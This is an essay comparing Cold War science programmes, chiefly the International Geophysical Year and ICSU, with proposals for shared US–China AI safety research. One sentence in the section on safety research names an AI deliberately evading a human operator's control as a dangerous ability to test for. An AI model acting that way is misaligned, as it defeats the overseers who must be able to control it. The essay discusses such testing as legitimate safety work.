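# Cold War and Global Science Programmes as Models for a Shared AI Safety Research Agenda

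## The comparison and the terms it needs

The United States and the Soviet Union did research together during the Cold War, their rivalry from the late 1940s to 1991. In 1957 and 1958, they and their allies measured the Earth's magnetism, oceans and upper atmosphere to a common timetable. They later shared weather research, docked two spacecraft in 1975 and, after a summit in 1985, began to plan a fusion reactor together. Throughout, each was preparing for nuclear war with the other. Since 2023, scientists, think tanks and a few diplomats have returned to these programmes because they want the United States, China and other countries to agree on research into the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). They ask whether the ways Cold War rivals agreed on research could work for AI safety.

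Governments now have a reason to ask whether Cold War science programmes can serve as models for shared AI safety research. After Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up an official dialogue on AI. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks binding agreements between them are probably out of reach for now. That leaves looser forms of cooperation, and the Cold War produced many of these.

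### Who draws the comparison

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, sort precedents for cooperation between rivals by motive. Rivals may cooperate because some risks cross borders and no state can manage them alone. A country that is ahead may share a safety device because it benefits if its rival has it too, as the United States did in the early 1960s when it gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Rivals may also let each other observe their preparations so that neither misreads them. Finally, some projects cost more than one country can pay. Bucknall and colleagues cite the International Space Station and ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in France, which has seven members, including the United States, Russia and China.

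Daniel Castro, of the Washington think tank ITIF, made the comparison with nuclear safety. In *China US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI* (2025), he argued that China and the United States can work together on the technical side without shared laws or aligned regulations. He proposed joint research, incident reporting, and red-team testing, in which testers attack a system to find its faults.

The economist Stephen Roach prefers space cooperation as a model. His *From Russia With Love* traces the Space Station back to a US–Soviet space agreement of 1972. Americans and Russians still staff the station together, despite Russia's invasions of Crimea in 2014 and Ukraine in 2022. Roach would like the United States and China to share large projects in the same way, including in AI. The two countries' science and technology agreement dates from 1979, but the version they signed in December 2024 leaves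 out AI, universities and private companies. One reader replied to Roach that the Space Station was a bounded engineering project, whereas AI is an industrial platform, a military capability and a source of economic power.

The International Geophysical Year (IGY), the coordinated study of the Earth and its surroundings from July 1957 to December 1958, serves as a general precedent for science under rivalry. An essay in the American Physical Society's APS News (2026) called it "a stunning success" and credited it with the first satellites, the discovery of the Van Allen radiation belts and the Antarctic Treaty of 1959. Historians are more guarded. *Cold War and Earth Sciences* (Doel, 2024), a survey of their work, quotes Adrian Howkins, who found in the IGY a "Jekyll and Hyde personality", both idealistic and a stage for political rivalry, and Michael Aaron Dennis, who called it "arms control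 by other means". Doel adds that recent scholars have generally stressed the cooperation.

A common objection to borrowing from such precedents is that AI differs too much from them, and it has come up most often in the literature on nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age. Critics of the method point out that nuclear weapons are one narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy; that software is hard to detect; that private bodies do much of the research; and that experts disagree about the risks. Hatz replies that a precedent can be useful without being a close match. It can supply concepts, serve as a warning against an approach that failed, or make people more willing to discuss an ambitious proposal. Learning that a successful nuclear policy would fail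 for AI is also useful. However, her sample leans towards weapons, treaties and inspection. Joint research poses a different problem, since rivals first have to agree on what to study.

Kimmel, a former US diplomat, warns in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that China may see proposals based on arms control as a covert way to contain its rise.

### Scientific contact across the Cold War

Around 1950, scientists on the two sides of the Cold War had almost no contact. In the Soviet Union, a campaign against foreign influence had made it dangerous to correspond with Western colleagues, and the United States refused visas to foreign scientists it suspected of Communist sympathies. Both governments hid their nuclear work. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about the design of atomic weapons was secret from the moment anyone produced it.

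Secrecy also extended to the earth sciences, because long-range aircraft, submarines and guided missiles travel through air, sea and near space, and aiming a missile requires exact figures for the shape of the Earth and its gravity. Doel reports that as the Cold War began, only physics received more military and government money than the earth sciences. Classification accompanied this funding, and the US military kept measurements of sea-floor depth secret. Frustrated earth scientists turned instead to maps that pictured the relief of the ocean basins, and Marie Tharp and Bruce Heezen published the first of these in 1957. The CIA meanwhile expanded its collection of intelligence on foreign earth science, work that suited geophysicists because their research took them all over the world.

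Joseph Stalin's death in March 1953 began to change this. His successors allowed Soviet scientists to travel more and to join international bodies. This did not mean that rivals would share laboratories. No Soviet bloc state helped found the European laboratory CERN in 1954, and only communist states founded the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, near Moscow, in 1956. *Science4Peace*, a 2025 appeal by particle physicists, nevertheless presents both as bridges between nations.

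The International Geophysical Year (IGY) included both Cold War blocs. Its sponsor was the International Council of Scientific Unions (ICSU), a nongovernmental federation of scientific unions and national academies, which set up a special committee (CSAGI, from its French initials) to plan and run it. Participants sent their observations to World Data Center A in the United States, B in the Soviet Union, and C in Europe and Japan. Sixty-seven countries took part. Estimates of the number of scientists range from Doel's 60,000 to the nearly 300,000 in Issues in Science and Technology's *The International Geophysical Year* (2026), probably because they differ on who counts as a scientist. ICSU later joined the World Meteorological Organization, the United Nations agency for weather, in the Global Atmospheric Research Programme (GARP).

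Governments took the leading role during détente, the easing of US–Soviet relations between about 1969 and 1979. President Richard Nixon announced "an era of negotiation" in his 1969 inaugural address. ChinaFile's *U.S.-Soviet Détente and the Future of U.S.-China Relations* (2025) recounts that by the end of his first term, Washington and Moscow had signed agreements on arms control and several kinds of cooperation. The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* emphasizes that the two governments found these shared interests despite many opposed ones, while the United States was fighting Soviet-aligned North Vietnam. As a model for joint work on AI safety, the article recommends the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, founded in this period, where researchers from East and West worked together near Vienna.

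Détente collapsed after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. The United States boycotted the 1980 Moscow Olympics and cut back official scientific exchanges. Yet GARP's successor, the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP), began that same year with both countries taking part. Relations thawed again from 1985, when Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader and met President Ronald Reagan in Geneva. ITER's *40 years ago in Geneva* traces the reactor to that summit. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991.

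### Agendas, programmes and facilities

A shared research agenda is a list of problems and methods that several parties agree to work on, separately or together. One example is the Singapore Consensus of 2025, in which researchers from China, the United States and elsewhere set out priorities for AI safety. Such a list takes little money or effort to write. The important questions afterwards are who does the work, who pays for it and who sees the results.

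In a parallel programme, such as the IGY, each country pays for and runs its own part of a common plan. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences and the National Science Foundation ran the American part of the IGY, with more than 1,100 grants worth over $43 million, and Soviet institutions ran the Soviet part. In a joint facility, such as ITER, several countries build and run one machine or laboratory together. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 study, explains that joint projects such as CERN and the Space Station are appealing because their high fixed costs exceed the budgets of universities and even some countries.

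The choice also determines how much the partners learn about one another. A country in a parallel programme can keep its instruments at home and share its readings, but engineers building parts for one reactor must know a good deal about everyone else's parts.

Both models have advocates in AI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) outlined an "AI Safety Project" modelled on ITER and CERN, an institution with large computing resources of its own, agreed access to developers' models, and leading experts working together. Sheehan's proposal, "AI safety in parallel", would require much less. The United States and China would each reduce the risks for their own reasons, whatever the other did, and would meet to compare threats and testing methods. This proposal has no common plan, so it falls short of a parallel programme in the IGY's sense.

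Bucknall and colleagues draw a related distinction between coordination, in which parties acknowledge shared views or pursue common goals independently, and collaboration, in which they pursue those goals jointly. Both categories are broad. Coordination includes the ministerial statement that 27 countries and the European Union signed in Seoul in 2024, which affirmed a shared intent but assigned no work. Collaboration includes a single joint testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes, which did not require building a laboratory.

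### Frontier AI, safety research and spillover

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write, program, translate and answer questions without separate training for each task. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) ties the term to training runs larger than any yet carried out, and sets the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Frontier AI is awkward to define in a regulation because any such figure goes out of date as developers build larger systems.

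AI safety research is technical work on making AI systems reliable, controllable and testable for dangerous abilities. Sheehan's examples of such abilities are discovering novel pathogens and deliberately evading a human operator's control. Testing for either requires tasks that would reveal the ability and a scoring method that a developer cannot easily fool. The field is narrower than AI policy and leaves out many other things people want from AI, such as fair hiring software or accurate news.

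Safety research can make a system more powerful as a side effect of making it safer. This is capability spillover, which Bucknall and colleagues call a "capability externality". Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers, a scoring program learns from their choices to predict which answers people will like, and the developer adjusts the model until it earns high scores. The method makes a model more likely to do what its users want and less likely to produce offensive replies, but it also makes the model better at following instructions, and therefore a better product.

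A government considering joint work with a rival faces two risks. The work might advance the capabilities of AI systems everywhere, including dangerous ones. It might also help the country that is behind more than the country that is ahead, narrowing a lead that the leader values. Sheehan suggests comparing a technique's safety gains with its capability gains. In his example, a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable would be worth giving even to an adversary. These numbers are only illustrative, and there is no agreed scale for measuring either gain, so two governments could accept his rule and still disagree about every technique.

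### Three questions for each programme

The Cold War programmes differed in subject, size and cost, but the same three questions can be put to all of them.

Programmes can differ in who sets their priorities. Scientists may draw up a list through a body such as ICSU and then look for money, or heads of government may choose a project and leave scientists to work out the details. Military patrons can also influence the priorities without being named in them. Doel describes a generation of historians who have determined which problems in the earth sciences gained priority, and why, by tracing the funding.

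What a government keeps secret may change over time, as an episode from the space race suggests. President John F. Kennedy proposed a joint flight to the Moon to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in 1961, and again before the United Nations in September 1963. Khrushchev declined the second offer because he feared that a joint expedition would expose Soviet defence systems. His son Sergei said more than thirty years later that Khrushchev had changed his mind by early November, having decided that he would learn more from American technology than he would give away. ZNetwork's *The AI Race and the Space Race* presents the story as a hopeful one for AI, but the evidence for Khrushchev's change of mind is his son's memory, and Kennedy died before anyone could test it.

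Roach attributes Russia and the United States' continued participation in the Space Station to mutual dependence. Russia supplied the thrust and the United States the solar power, neither could run the station alone, and both had already spent too much to walk away. Talks between governments don't bind the parties in this way. Kimmel recalls that when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended its climate talks with the United States along with several military and law-enforcement dialogues.

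## How the International Geophysical Year was planned, 1950–1957

The International Geophysical Year began as a plan to repeat the International Polar Years of 1882–83 and 1932–33. In each, scientists from many countries ran stations, most of them in the Arctic, that recorded the weather, the Earth's magnetism and the aurora over the same months. Together, the stations could show how far a magnetic storm reached, which a single expedition could not. The Second Polar Year produced useful results despite the economic depression, although the Second World War delayed their publication. By 1950 geophysicists had rockets and much better radio instruments, and some of them wanted to hold a third Polar Year.

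### From a dinner party to an international committee

On 5 April 1950 the physicist James Van Allen and his wife Abigail gave a dinner at their house in Silver Spring, Maryland. Van Allen's group at Johns Hopkins University sent instruments into the upper atmosphere on rockets. The guests included Sydney Chapman, the guest of honour, a British geophysicist on his way to a conference at the California Institute of Technology, and Lloyd Berkner, an American radio engineer who had gone to Antarctica with Richard Byrd in 1928. Korsmo (2007) recounts in *The Genesis of the International Geophysical Year* that Chapman and Berkner took up the idea of a third polar year after dinner. Van Allen recalled testing a seismograph and a magnetometer in 1934–35 for a belated part of the previous polar year.

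The first two polar years were 50 years apart, and the same interval would have put the third in the 1980s. According to a NASA history reproduced by American Spacecraft, Berkner argued that instruments had improved so much since the early 1930s that 25 years was long enough to wait. Chapman pointed out that 1957–58 would fall near the peak of the Sun's 11-year activity cycle, when magnetic storms and auroras are common. The Second Polar Year had fallen near a minimum, so scientists could compare the two.

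Supporters took the proposal to about 20 geophysicists at Caltech in May and to a larger conference at Pennsylvania State University in July. In September they put it to the Mixed Commission on the Ionosphere in Brussels. The ionosphere is the electrically charged part of the upper atmosphere, which reflects radio waves. The commission was a joint body of three international unions, for radio science, for astronomy, and for geodesy and geophysics (the IUGG). It endorsed the plan, and the unions passed it to their parent body, ICSU. Bulkeley (2008), in *Aspects of the Soviet IGY*, a history written from Russian and other archives, judges that approval at this level made a third polar year almost certain. Approval had taken five months, and no Soviet scientist had attended any of the meetings.

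The plan soon expanded beyond the polar regions. At a meeting of specialists in terrestrial magnetism in August 1951, chaired by Chapman, the Danish meteorologist Johannes Egedal argued that stations should cover the whole Earth, especially the equator. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) strongly supported him. According to the WMO's bulletin, opinion by 1951 was moving towards a worldwide geophysical year rather than a polar year extended to lower latitudes. Egedal then suggested to Chapman that a new name would best reflect the change, and ICSU approved "International Geophysical Year".

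ICSU set up its special committee in 1952. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the IGY, the first eight members were named in March. Bulkeley writes that ICSU asked the Belgian radio scientist Ernest Herbays in May to convene them. The committee first met in October, and invitations went out to scientific unions and national academies in November. The committee took the name CSAGI when it met in Brussels from 30 June to 3 July 1953. Chapman became president, Berkner vice-president and the Belgian Marcel Nicolet secretary-general. Its members represented scientific unions rather than countries, an arrangement that Korsmo calls a revolution in scientific governance.

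Countries wrote much of the programme. The American Alpine Club's *The International Geophysical Year, 1957-1958* (1954) describes the process in the United States. The National Academy of Sciences formed a national committee in February 1953 at ICSU's request. Working groups drafted proposals, which CSAGI studied in Brussels alongside those of other countries. CSAGI gave national committees until May 1954 to submit detailed programmes and fitted them together at its assembly in Rome that autumn. It had no stations or ships of its own, so it had to find a country willing to make each observation it recommended.

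### Which subjects qualified

The main test for admitting a subject to the IGY was whether it was a worldwide phenomenon that needed observers at several stations at once. Some subjects clearly qualified. Korff (1954), in *International Geophysical Year*, described such phenomena, and his examples included auroras, the Earth's magnetism, cosmic rays, the weather and the reflection of radio signals from the ionosphere.

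Tide gauges had recorded sea levels about half a foot lower in each hemisphere's spring than in its autumn. Nobody knew whether the missing water had crossed the equator or had only moved from the coasts, where the gauges stood, to the middle of the oceans. Comparing old records from different places did not help, because a station needed about 20 years of readings to give a meaningful average. The US National Science Foundation said in its annual report for 1954 that scientists could learn as much or more from one year of simultaneous measurements. The American plan for the Geophysical Year therefore called for temporary gauges at some 40 stations, chiefly on islands and in the Southern Hemisphere, with weekly readings of water temperature down to about 1,000 feet. The report made a similar case for the ionosphere, because a national network could not be used to forecast radio conditions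 over the regions between one country's stations and the next.

*Scientific Programme of the International Geophysical Year 1957-58* (Chapman, 1955) gives different reasons for including other subjects. Glaciers change too slowly for the hour of a measurement to matter, but surveying many of them from fixed markers within the same 18 months would give later scientists a baseline. Earthquake recording and gravity measurement were included because expeditions would be going to Antarctic and island sites that scientists could rarely reach. Astronomers would measure longitudes and latitudes again, partly because IGY weather and ionospheric data would make their results more exact. They also planned to photograph the Moon against the stars from about 20 observatories, which Chapman expected to reduce the uncertainty in the width of the oceans from 200–300 feet to about 100.

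The reasons for including a discipline were broad, but they still excluded some. The First Polar Year had included botany, zoology and ethnology. Chapman's first detailed sketch of the IGY, presented in Canberra in September 1952, still listed geography and geology as possible disciplines, but neither had a heading in the final programme. *Between Stalinism and Infrastructural Globalism* (Olšáková, 2017) lists the programme's 14 divisions. Several covered organisation, such as the calendar of observing days and the publication of results. The scientific divisions dealt mostly with the Sun, the atmosphere and the Earth's magnetic field. Oceans and glaciers came next in the list, and seismology and gravity were near the end.

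The choice of subjects gave Western organisers a scientific reason to include their rivals. A gap the size of the Soviet Union would spoil a global map of the aurora, though it would hardly affect a laboratory experiment. Each side could take part by reading its own instruments on its own territory, but participants had to agree on methods. The WMO supervised standard weather instruments, and a committee of the international physics union specified two standard cosmic-ray detectors.

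### Chains of stations and shared days

CSAGI could not cover the whole Earth evenly, so it concentrated stations in the Arctic, the Antarctic and the tropics, and along north-south lines. Stations on one meridian share the same solar time, so a difference between their readings is more likely to come from latitude than from the time of day. Chapman named three such lines, at 70–80° west, 10° east and 140° east. Bulkeley counts four in the final programme and credits the Soviet committee with much of the work of managing two, at 110° and 140° east.

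The United States planned a chain of weather stations along the western line, from Eureka in the Canadian Arctic to the South Pole. Existing stations ran from Eureka around Hudson Bay, through Buffalo and across the Caribbean to Balboa in Panama. Eight new stations would extend the chain to the Pole, five on the west coast of South America and three in Antarctica. For four of the South American sites, the United States would supply equipment and technical guidance, and Ecuador, Peru, Chile and Argentina would supply a total of 16 observers. Meteorologists hoped to learn whether weather changes in the Southern Hemisphere caused later changes in the north, or whether something higher in the atmosphere caused both.

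CSAGI marked three days in each month as Regular World Days, on which every station would observe more intensively. Weather stations, for example, would measure air temperature aloft four times instead of twice, and would try to send their balloons to 30 kilometres instead of 20. The WMO separately designated four ten-day World Meteorological Intervals a year.

The organisers could not schedule solar activity, so they also set up a warning system. A solar flare, a sudden outburst from the Sun's surface, can disturb the ionosphere almost at once, but the magnetic storm and auroras that often follow usually arrive a day or more later. This gave observers who saw a flare time to alert everyone else. The World Warning Center, at Fort Belvoir outside Washington, could call an Alert, which stations could keep up indefinitely. It could also call a Special World Interval, the most intense level of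 observation, which they could keep up for only four days.

The alert system had its first serious use before the IGY officially opened on 1 July 1957. Stations were rehearsing throughout June, and on 24 June staff at an observatory run by NIZMIR, the Soviet institute for geomagnetic and radio research near Moscow, saw the first signs of a major solar flare. NIZMIR suggested an Alert, and Fort Belvoir called one on 25 June. A second flare came on 28 June, in the middle of three Regular World Days. On 30 June Fort Belvoir raised the Alert to a Special World Interval, which lasted until 3 July. The organisers later added 30 June to the data sets of some disciplines.

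The episode shows the value of Soviet participation. Soviet observatories were spread so widely that in summer they could watch the Sun for 22 hours a day. In the first alert, American officials acted within a day on a judgement made by Soviet astronomers.

### The Pentagon's earlier work on the same subjects

Berkner had already come across most of these subjects in a military setting. In 1946 he became executive secretary of the board known from 1947 as the US Research and Development Board, under Vannevar Bush, who had overseen the wartime mobilisation of American science. The board reported to the secretary of defense. It planned research and divided the work among the army, navy and air force. Its many committees and panels brought officers together with civilian scientists. One committee settled a dispute over ice research by assigning sea ice to the navy and snow and permafrost on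 land to the army.

Korsmo calls the board an "incubator" for the IGY. She found that its panels and working groups had considered every topic the IGY would study five to ten years earlier, and that many of their members later sat on IGY committees. In her most specific example, a panel under Henry Booker, who had worked with Berkner on radio propagation, reported in late 1950 that the world had too few stations observing the ionosphere in the right places. It recommended a chain near 75° west, linking Canadian and American stations with others down the west coast of South America. Two years later, international plans for the IGY included that line and two more, through Europe and the Far East.

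The armed services had practical reasons to care about geophysics. The navy expected to fight at the Soviet Union's outlets to the Atlantic and needed to operate in sea ice. The shortest air route between the United States and the Soviet Union crossed the Arctic, where magnetic storms are worst, so the military wanted radio links that would survive them. The National Science Foundation publicly acknowledged such uses in its 1954 report, which listed missile guidance among the applications of geomagnetism and described radio blackouts in the north as a problem "of immediate concern".

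The evidence shows that the American scientists who shaped the programme had already thought about these problems together, at military expense and with military uses in view. Even the conference that brought Chapman to America in 1950 received money from the armed services. But the evidence does not show that the Pentagon gave CSAGI a list of topics. The board's panels covered all the physical sciences, so an overlap with the IGY's topics was likely in any case, and Booker's panel reported some months after the dinner at Silver Spring. Physicists and generals needed the same measurements of the Arctic sky, so a choice made on scientific grounds could serve both.

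Berkner's career makes it even harder to separate the IGY's science from Cold War politics. He advised the State Department on top-secret psychological warfare and favoured using international scientific meetings to find out what Eastern bloc scientists knew. He also argued that governments should turn to scientists for solutions to global problems. Korsmo reports that a biography of Berkner, based largely on newly declassified papers, surprised several IGY veterans who had known nothing about his other work.

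### The Soviet Academy's long silence

The founders knew that a geophysical year without the Soviet Union would not be truly global. At the 1951 meeting, Egedal had worried about "non-cooperation of certain great nations". The Soviet Academy of Sciences was barely represented in ICSU's unions, and the Soviet campaign against foreign influence had given its scientists reason to stay away. In 1949 Stalin had presided over a Politburo meeting on Soviet geology, after which leading geologists lost their posts and at least four died under interrogation or in the camps. Vladimir Belousov, who later led the Soviet side of the IGY abroad, was reprimanded for citing foreign authorities as equal to Soviet ones.

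Western scientists had also given offence. In 1950 the International Astronomical Union, one of the few bodies with Soviet members, agreed to hold its next assembly in Leningrad. After China entered the Korean War, the union's Swedish president cancelled that plan despite vigorous Soviet objections, and the astronomers met in Rome in September 1952.

The first invitation went to Moscow that same month, in a letter of 8 September 1952 from F. J. M. Stratton, ICSU's general secretary. Bulkeley found the letter in the Academy's archive; Korsmo dates the invitation to 1953. Alexander Topchiev, the Academy's chief scientific secretary, had the letter translated and asked the relevant departments for comments. The department of geophysics and geography replied warmly in January 1953. The department of physics and mathematics replied only after Topchiev sent a reminder in June, and blamed the delay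 on internal consultations. Meanwhile Herbays, Chapman and another ICSU officer had each written again.

Bulkeley thinks that senior academicians, with one exception, did not want to commit themselves either way until after Stalin's death in March 1953. On 4 March 1954, 18 months after Stratton's letter, the Academy's president, Alexander Nesmeyanov, sent Chapman the first sign that it would join the IGY. The Academy had also decided to join the IUGG, after 25 years outside it, and in April the Soviet foreign minister announced that the Soviet Union would join UNESCO. The Academy's decision on the IGY was therefore part of the wider Soviet opening after Stalin's death. Scientific tradition may also have helped, since Russian and then Soviet scientists had played a large part in both polar years.

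Two assemblies met in Rome in September 1954, first the IUGG's and then CSAGI's. The Soviet Academy sent 11 men to the first but, through some confusion in Moscow, appointed nobody to the second. On 25 September, Belousov and three colleagues met the CSAGI officers privately in a hotel room. They asked for better representation of large countries such as India, China and the Soviet Union, and for more physics of the solid Earth, namely seismology, gravity measurement and the electric currents that flow through the ground. The officers explained that CSAGI's members came from unions, not countries, but promised that they could easily reach an agreement on both points.

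Belousov and his colleagues then left for an eight-day research tour of the volcanoes and earthquake stations of southern Italy. CSAGI opened without them on 30 September. Nesmeyanov cabled their credentials that day, but the cable reached them only on 2 October. Every evening a courier carried the working groups' papers to their base in Naples. They returned to Rome on the evening of 3 October and attended the closing session the next day. Belousov told the assembly that the Academy hoped to take part in every branch of the IGY and to send expeditions to the Arctic, the Antarctic, the tropics and the oceans.

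The Soviet delegates had missed every working group, and so had no say in the detailed resolutions, including one to launch artificial satellites. They did get the solid-Earth research they wanted, at least on paper. Chapman's programme of March 1955 had a one-sentence section on seismology and gravity, and put earth currents under geomagnetism. At the next assembly, in Brussels in September 1955, the Soviet delegates offered three new permanent seismic stations in the Arctic. Their request to include solid-Earth research was small and mainly scientific, and CSAGI's rules were loose enough to accommodate it, so it required almost nothing of the other members.

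### Competing for places on the map

Antarctica was more sensitive. In Rome, CSAGI had called on as many nations as possible to set up stations there, and had named gaps to fill, such as the Knox Coast in the sector Australia claimed. When the Soviet delegates announced they would like to come, the Eisenhower administration was alarmed, because it had long aimed to keep the Soviet Union off the continent. The Operations Coordinating Board, a White House body for Cold War policy, formed a working group on the problem.

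Berkner had taken charge of CSAGI's Antarctic planning. According to Bulkeley, he tried to complete the map before the Soviet committee could formally announce an expedition. CSAGI would have had to notify every national committee of a meeting, so Berkner arranged to hold one under the IUGG, in Paris on 1 May 1955, and to invite only the eight countries that had already announced Antarctic plans. The IUGG's general secretary, Georges Laclavère, was in India, and the letters went out late. By then the Soviet Academy had joined the IUGG, and Laclavère had to consider his future dealings with it. When he heard that a Belgian scientist had mentioned a possible expedition, he treated this as a reason to include more countries, and on 10 June he sent Belousov all the papers.

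Belousov reached Paris on 8 July, the third day of the meeting. The Americans had already promised two extra stations, one of them on the Knox Coast, and Norway had claimed the other area that the Soviet Academy wanted. Belousov argued for the Knox Coast, then accepted sites deep in the interior. Using trains of tractors and sledges, Soviet teams later built Vostok station there, near the South Geomagnetic Pole, and briefly occupied the Pole of Inaccessibility, the point farthest from any coast. The Western policy of exclusion had ended. Rivalry had also produced stations that CSAGI could not have ordered, since only one of the two extra American promises had been fully discussed in Washington beforehand.

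The same competition was open at the Brussels assembly that September. Korsmo reports that the Soviet programme matched the American one in breadth and went further in some disciplines. The Soviet Union offered 15 of the 48 research ships planned for the IGY, and its plans for sea ice, permafrost and Arctic rivers led the United States to enlarge its own work in both polar regions. At the Barcelona assembly in September 1956, Ivan Bardin, the metallurgist who now headed the Soviet committee, confirmed that his country had an IGY satellite project but gave no details.

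### Stations promised and stations built

The official list has 2,456 stations, counting each site once. The United States ran 558 of them (23 percent), the Soviet Union 223 (9 percent) and Britain 129 (5 percent), while over 60 other countries ran the rest. Other counts are higher. Zwart, writing for the American Geophysical Union, gives about 8,000 stations, and Soviet sources often claim 500 for their country alone. Bulkeley explains that the Soviet figure counts each discipline at a site as a separate station, so a hut with a magnetometer and a weather balloon counts as two.

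According to the National Academies, 46 countries first agreed to take part, and the number had grown to 67 by the end. Mainland China, an important member, withdrew two days before the opening in a dispute over Taiwan.

The Soviet programme came close to failure. It involved 80 institutes and departments and needed 400 types of equipment, 30 of them new. The organisers had half as much time as the Americans and far fewer staff. In November 1956, Bardin told the Academy to expect 350 stations. By then the Academy's leaders knew that institute directors were spending IGY money on other things, a common practice in Soviet management. They created an emergency committee to stop it, but the committee did not start work until January 1957. The construction deadline slipped from February to June, and about 50 stations still missed it. At the end of 1957, 18 Arctic stations had still not begun recording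 38 types of data.

The cost also rose far above the original budget of 13 million roubles. The government added 2.4 million in late 1957, but by early 1958 the likely bill was about 25 million. The IGY committee blamed the government for breaking a financial promise, and Communist Party officials for failing to see the risk to national prestige. The Ministry of Finance blamed overspending, especially by the Ministry of Communications. The committee eventually cut back its Arctic research.

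By spring 1958, leading Soviet scientists believed that only another year of observation could justify the expense of the IGY. The American committee had promised Congress that the programme would end in December 1958 and that the committee would not ask for more money. The two sides settled on an extension through 1959, which the Americans called "International Geophysical Cooperation" and the Soviet Union kept calling the IGY.

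### Ideals and interests

Participants tended to describe the IGY as a triumph over politics. Chapman said it proved that nations could work together however serious their political problems. Morgan, writing in the Dartmouth Alumni Magazine in June 1957, described scientists at the unions' assemblies as "oblivious of their individual national affiliations". Berkner told an audience in Geneva in 1958 that national communities had led the work from below, under a non-political committee. This view has lasted, and in 2026 Issues in Science and Technology wrote of "a rare moment of unity".

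Olšáková considers this reading idealistic and tests it in Czechoslovakia, Poland and East Germany, where participants had the least freedom. Czechoslovak scientists called a national conference on the IGY in March 1953, a year before the Soviet Academy reached its decision. They suffered for acting without Moscow's permission, and final Soviet approval took another three years. Romania, by contrast, joined only just before the start, after Moscow intervened. Moscow also hosted the regional secretariat through which the Eastern bloc took part. Olšáková adds that the measurements had strategic value, since geophysical data could help experts estimate the size of a rival's nuclear tests. For these countries, Berkner's claim about leadership from below is therefore hard to sustain. Yet she also finds that, despite Soviet control, the IGY gave their scientists their first connection to a worldwide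 network in nearly a decade.

Korsmo takes a middle position, finding it difficult to say where national interests ended and scientific ones began, because the Second World War had already taught governments what science could do for them. The planning record supports her view, though the mixture varied between decisions. Scientists introduced the rule about simultaneous observation, which determined most of the subjects. National rivalry more strongly influenced where the stations went, above all in Antarctica, and how much each side was willing to spend. The Soviet delay of 1952–54 was due more to fear at home than to the programme itself, which nobody in the Academy's surviving records seems to have opposed on its merits.

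Artyom Povzner, the administrator of the Soviet IGY committee, wrote in 1966 that the IGY had achieved so much only because the interests of Soviet and international science had coincided. He recalled that at the time it had seemed the natural way to transform Soviet geophysics, not something that would happen only once.

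## The International Council of Scientific Unions as a go-between

ICSU's form was a response to the failure of its predecessor, the International Research Council. That council began in 1919 by excluding scientists from the countries that had lost the First World War, as well as revolutionary Russia. ICSU replaced it in Brussels in 1931. According to Kaiser's encyclopedia article *International Council for Science*, the main change was a dual membership of national scientific bodies, such as academies, and international unions, each for one field of science. ICSU started with 40 national bodies and eight unions, and the unions had a more independent role than before.

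No treaty created ICSU, and no government had a seat in it. Lalli (2024) explains in *From Diplomacy to Physics and Back Again* that international law began to distinguish clearly between intergovernmental and nongovernmental organisations only after the United Nations was founded in 1945. ICSU and its unions were classed as nongovernmental, but they still depended partly on government money. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, signed an agreement with ICSU in December 1946 and offered the unions $200,000 for travel, publications and the repair of research stations.

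The two kinds of membership gave organisers more than one way to reach a scientist. While the Soviet Academy was silent about the IGY, Chapman and others suggested that the astronomers' union, which had a few Soviet members, might nominate one of them to CSAGI, but nothing came of the suggestion.

Sending academicians to ICSU committed a government to very little. A treaty conference would have raised the question of which governments recognised each other, but an academy that joined ICSU signed nothing on its government's behalf. In October 1958, ICSU's general assembly resolved that membership had "no implication to recognition of the government" of the territory concerned.

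### How far the Soviet Academy was nongovernmental

The Soviet Academy of Sciences was formally a national scientific body like any other, but in practice the Communist Party decided what it could join. Da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov trace the approvals through Russian archives in *Socialist Internationalism and Science Diplomacy Across the Iron Curtain*. The party's Central Committee approved the Academy's requests to join the crystallographers' union in April 1954 and the IUGG, the union for geodesy and geophysics, in January 1955. In May 1955 ICSU itself approached Yakov Malik, the Soviet ambassador in London, and a month later the Politburo, the party's highest body, approved the Academy's application to join ICSU.

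Soviet delegates also travelled with instructions. Those at the astronomers' assembly of 1948 were to oppose any use of the meeting for "reactionary political purposes" and to seek official status for Russian. The meteorologist A. S. Monin, one of the four men who met CSAGI's officers in a Rome hotel in 1954, was then working in the Central Committee's science department, and Bulkeley thinks he probably attended in a political capacity. The IUGG was supposed to nominate the Soviet members of CSAGI, but in April 1955 Bardin told CSAGI who the two Soviet "representatives" would be.

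The party approved for its own reasons. Vladimir Kirillin, who headed the Central Committee's science department, supported joining the International Union of Pure and Applied Physics (IUPAP) because more contact would help Soviet science and bring in broad information about foreign achievements. Soviet nuclear physicists had also used the standing they gained by building the bomb to lobby their leaders for exchanges with foreign colleagues.

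Western physicists disagreed about how to treat such colleagues. In 1960, when IUPAP was choosing a president, Nevill Mott of Britain was reluctant to give the post to a country whose government controlled science so closely and where the idea of an independent scientist was only beginning to take hold. Robert Brode of the United States wanted a French president followed by a Russian. The assembly elected Homi Bhabha of India, with an unwritten understanding that a Soviet president would come later. Dmitry Blokhintsev, who had directed the institute at Dubna, took office in 1966, and the Soviet astronomer Viktor Ambartsumian became president of ICSU in 1968.

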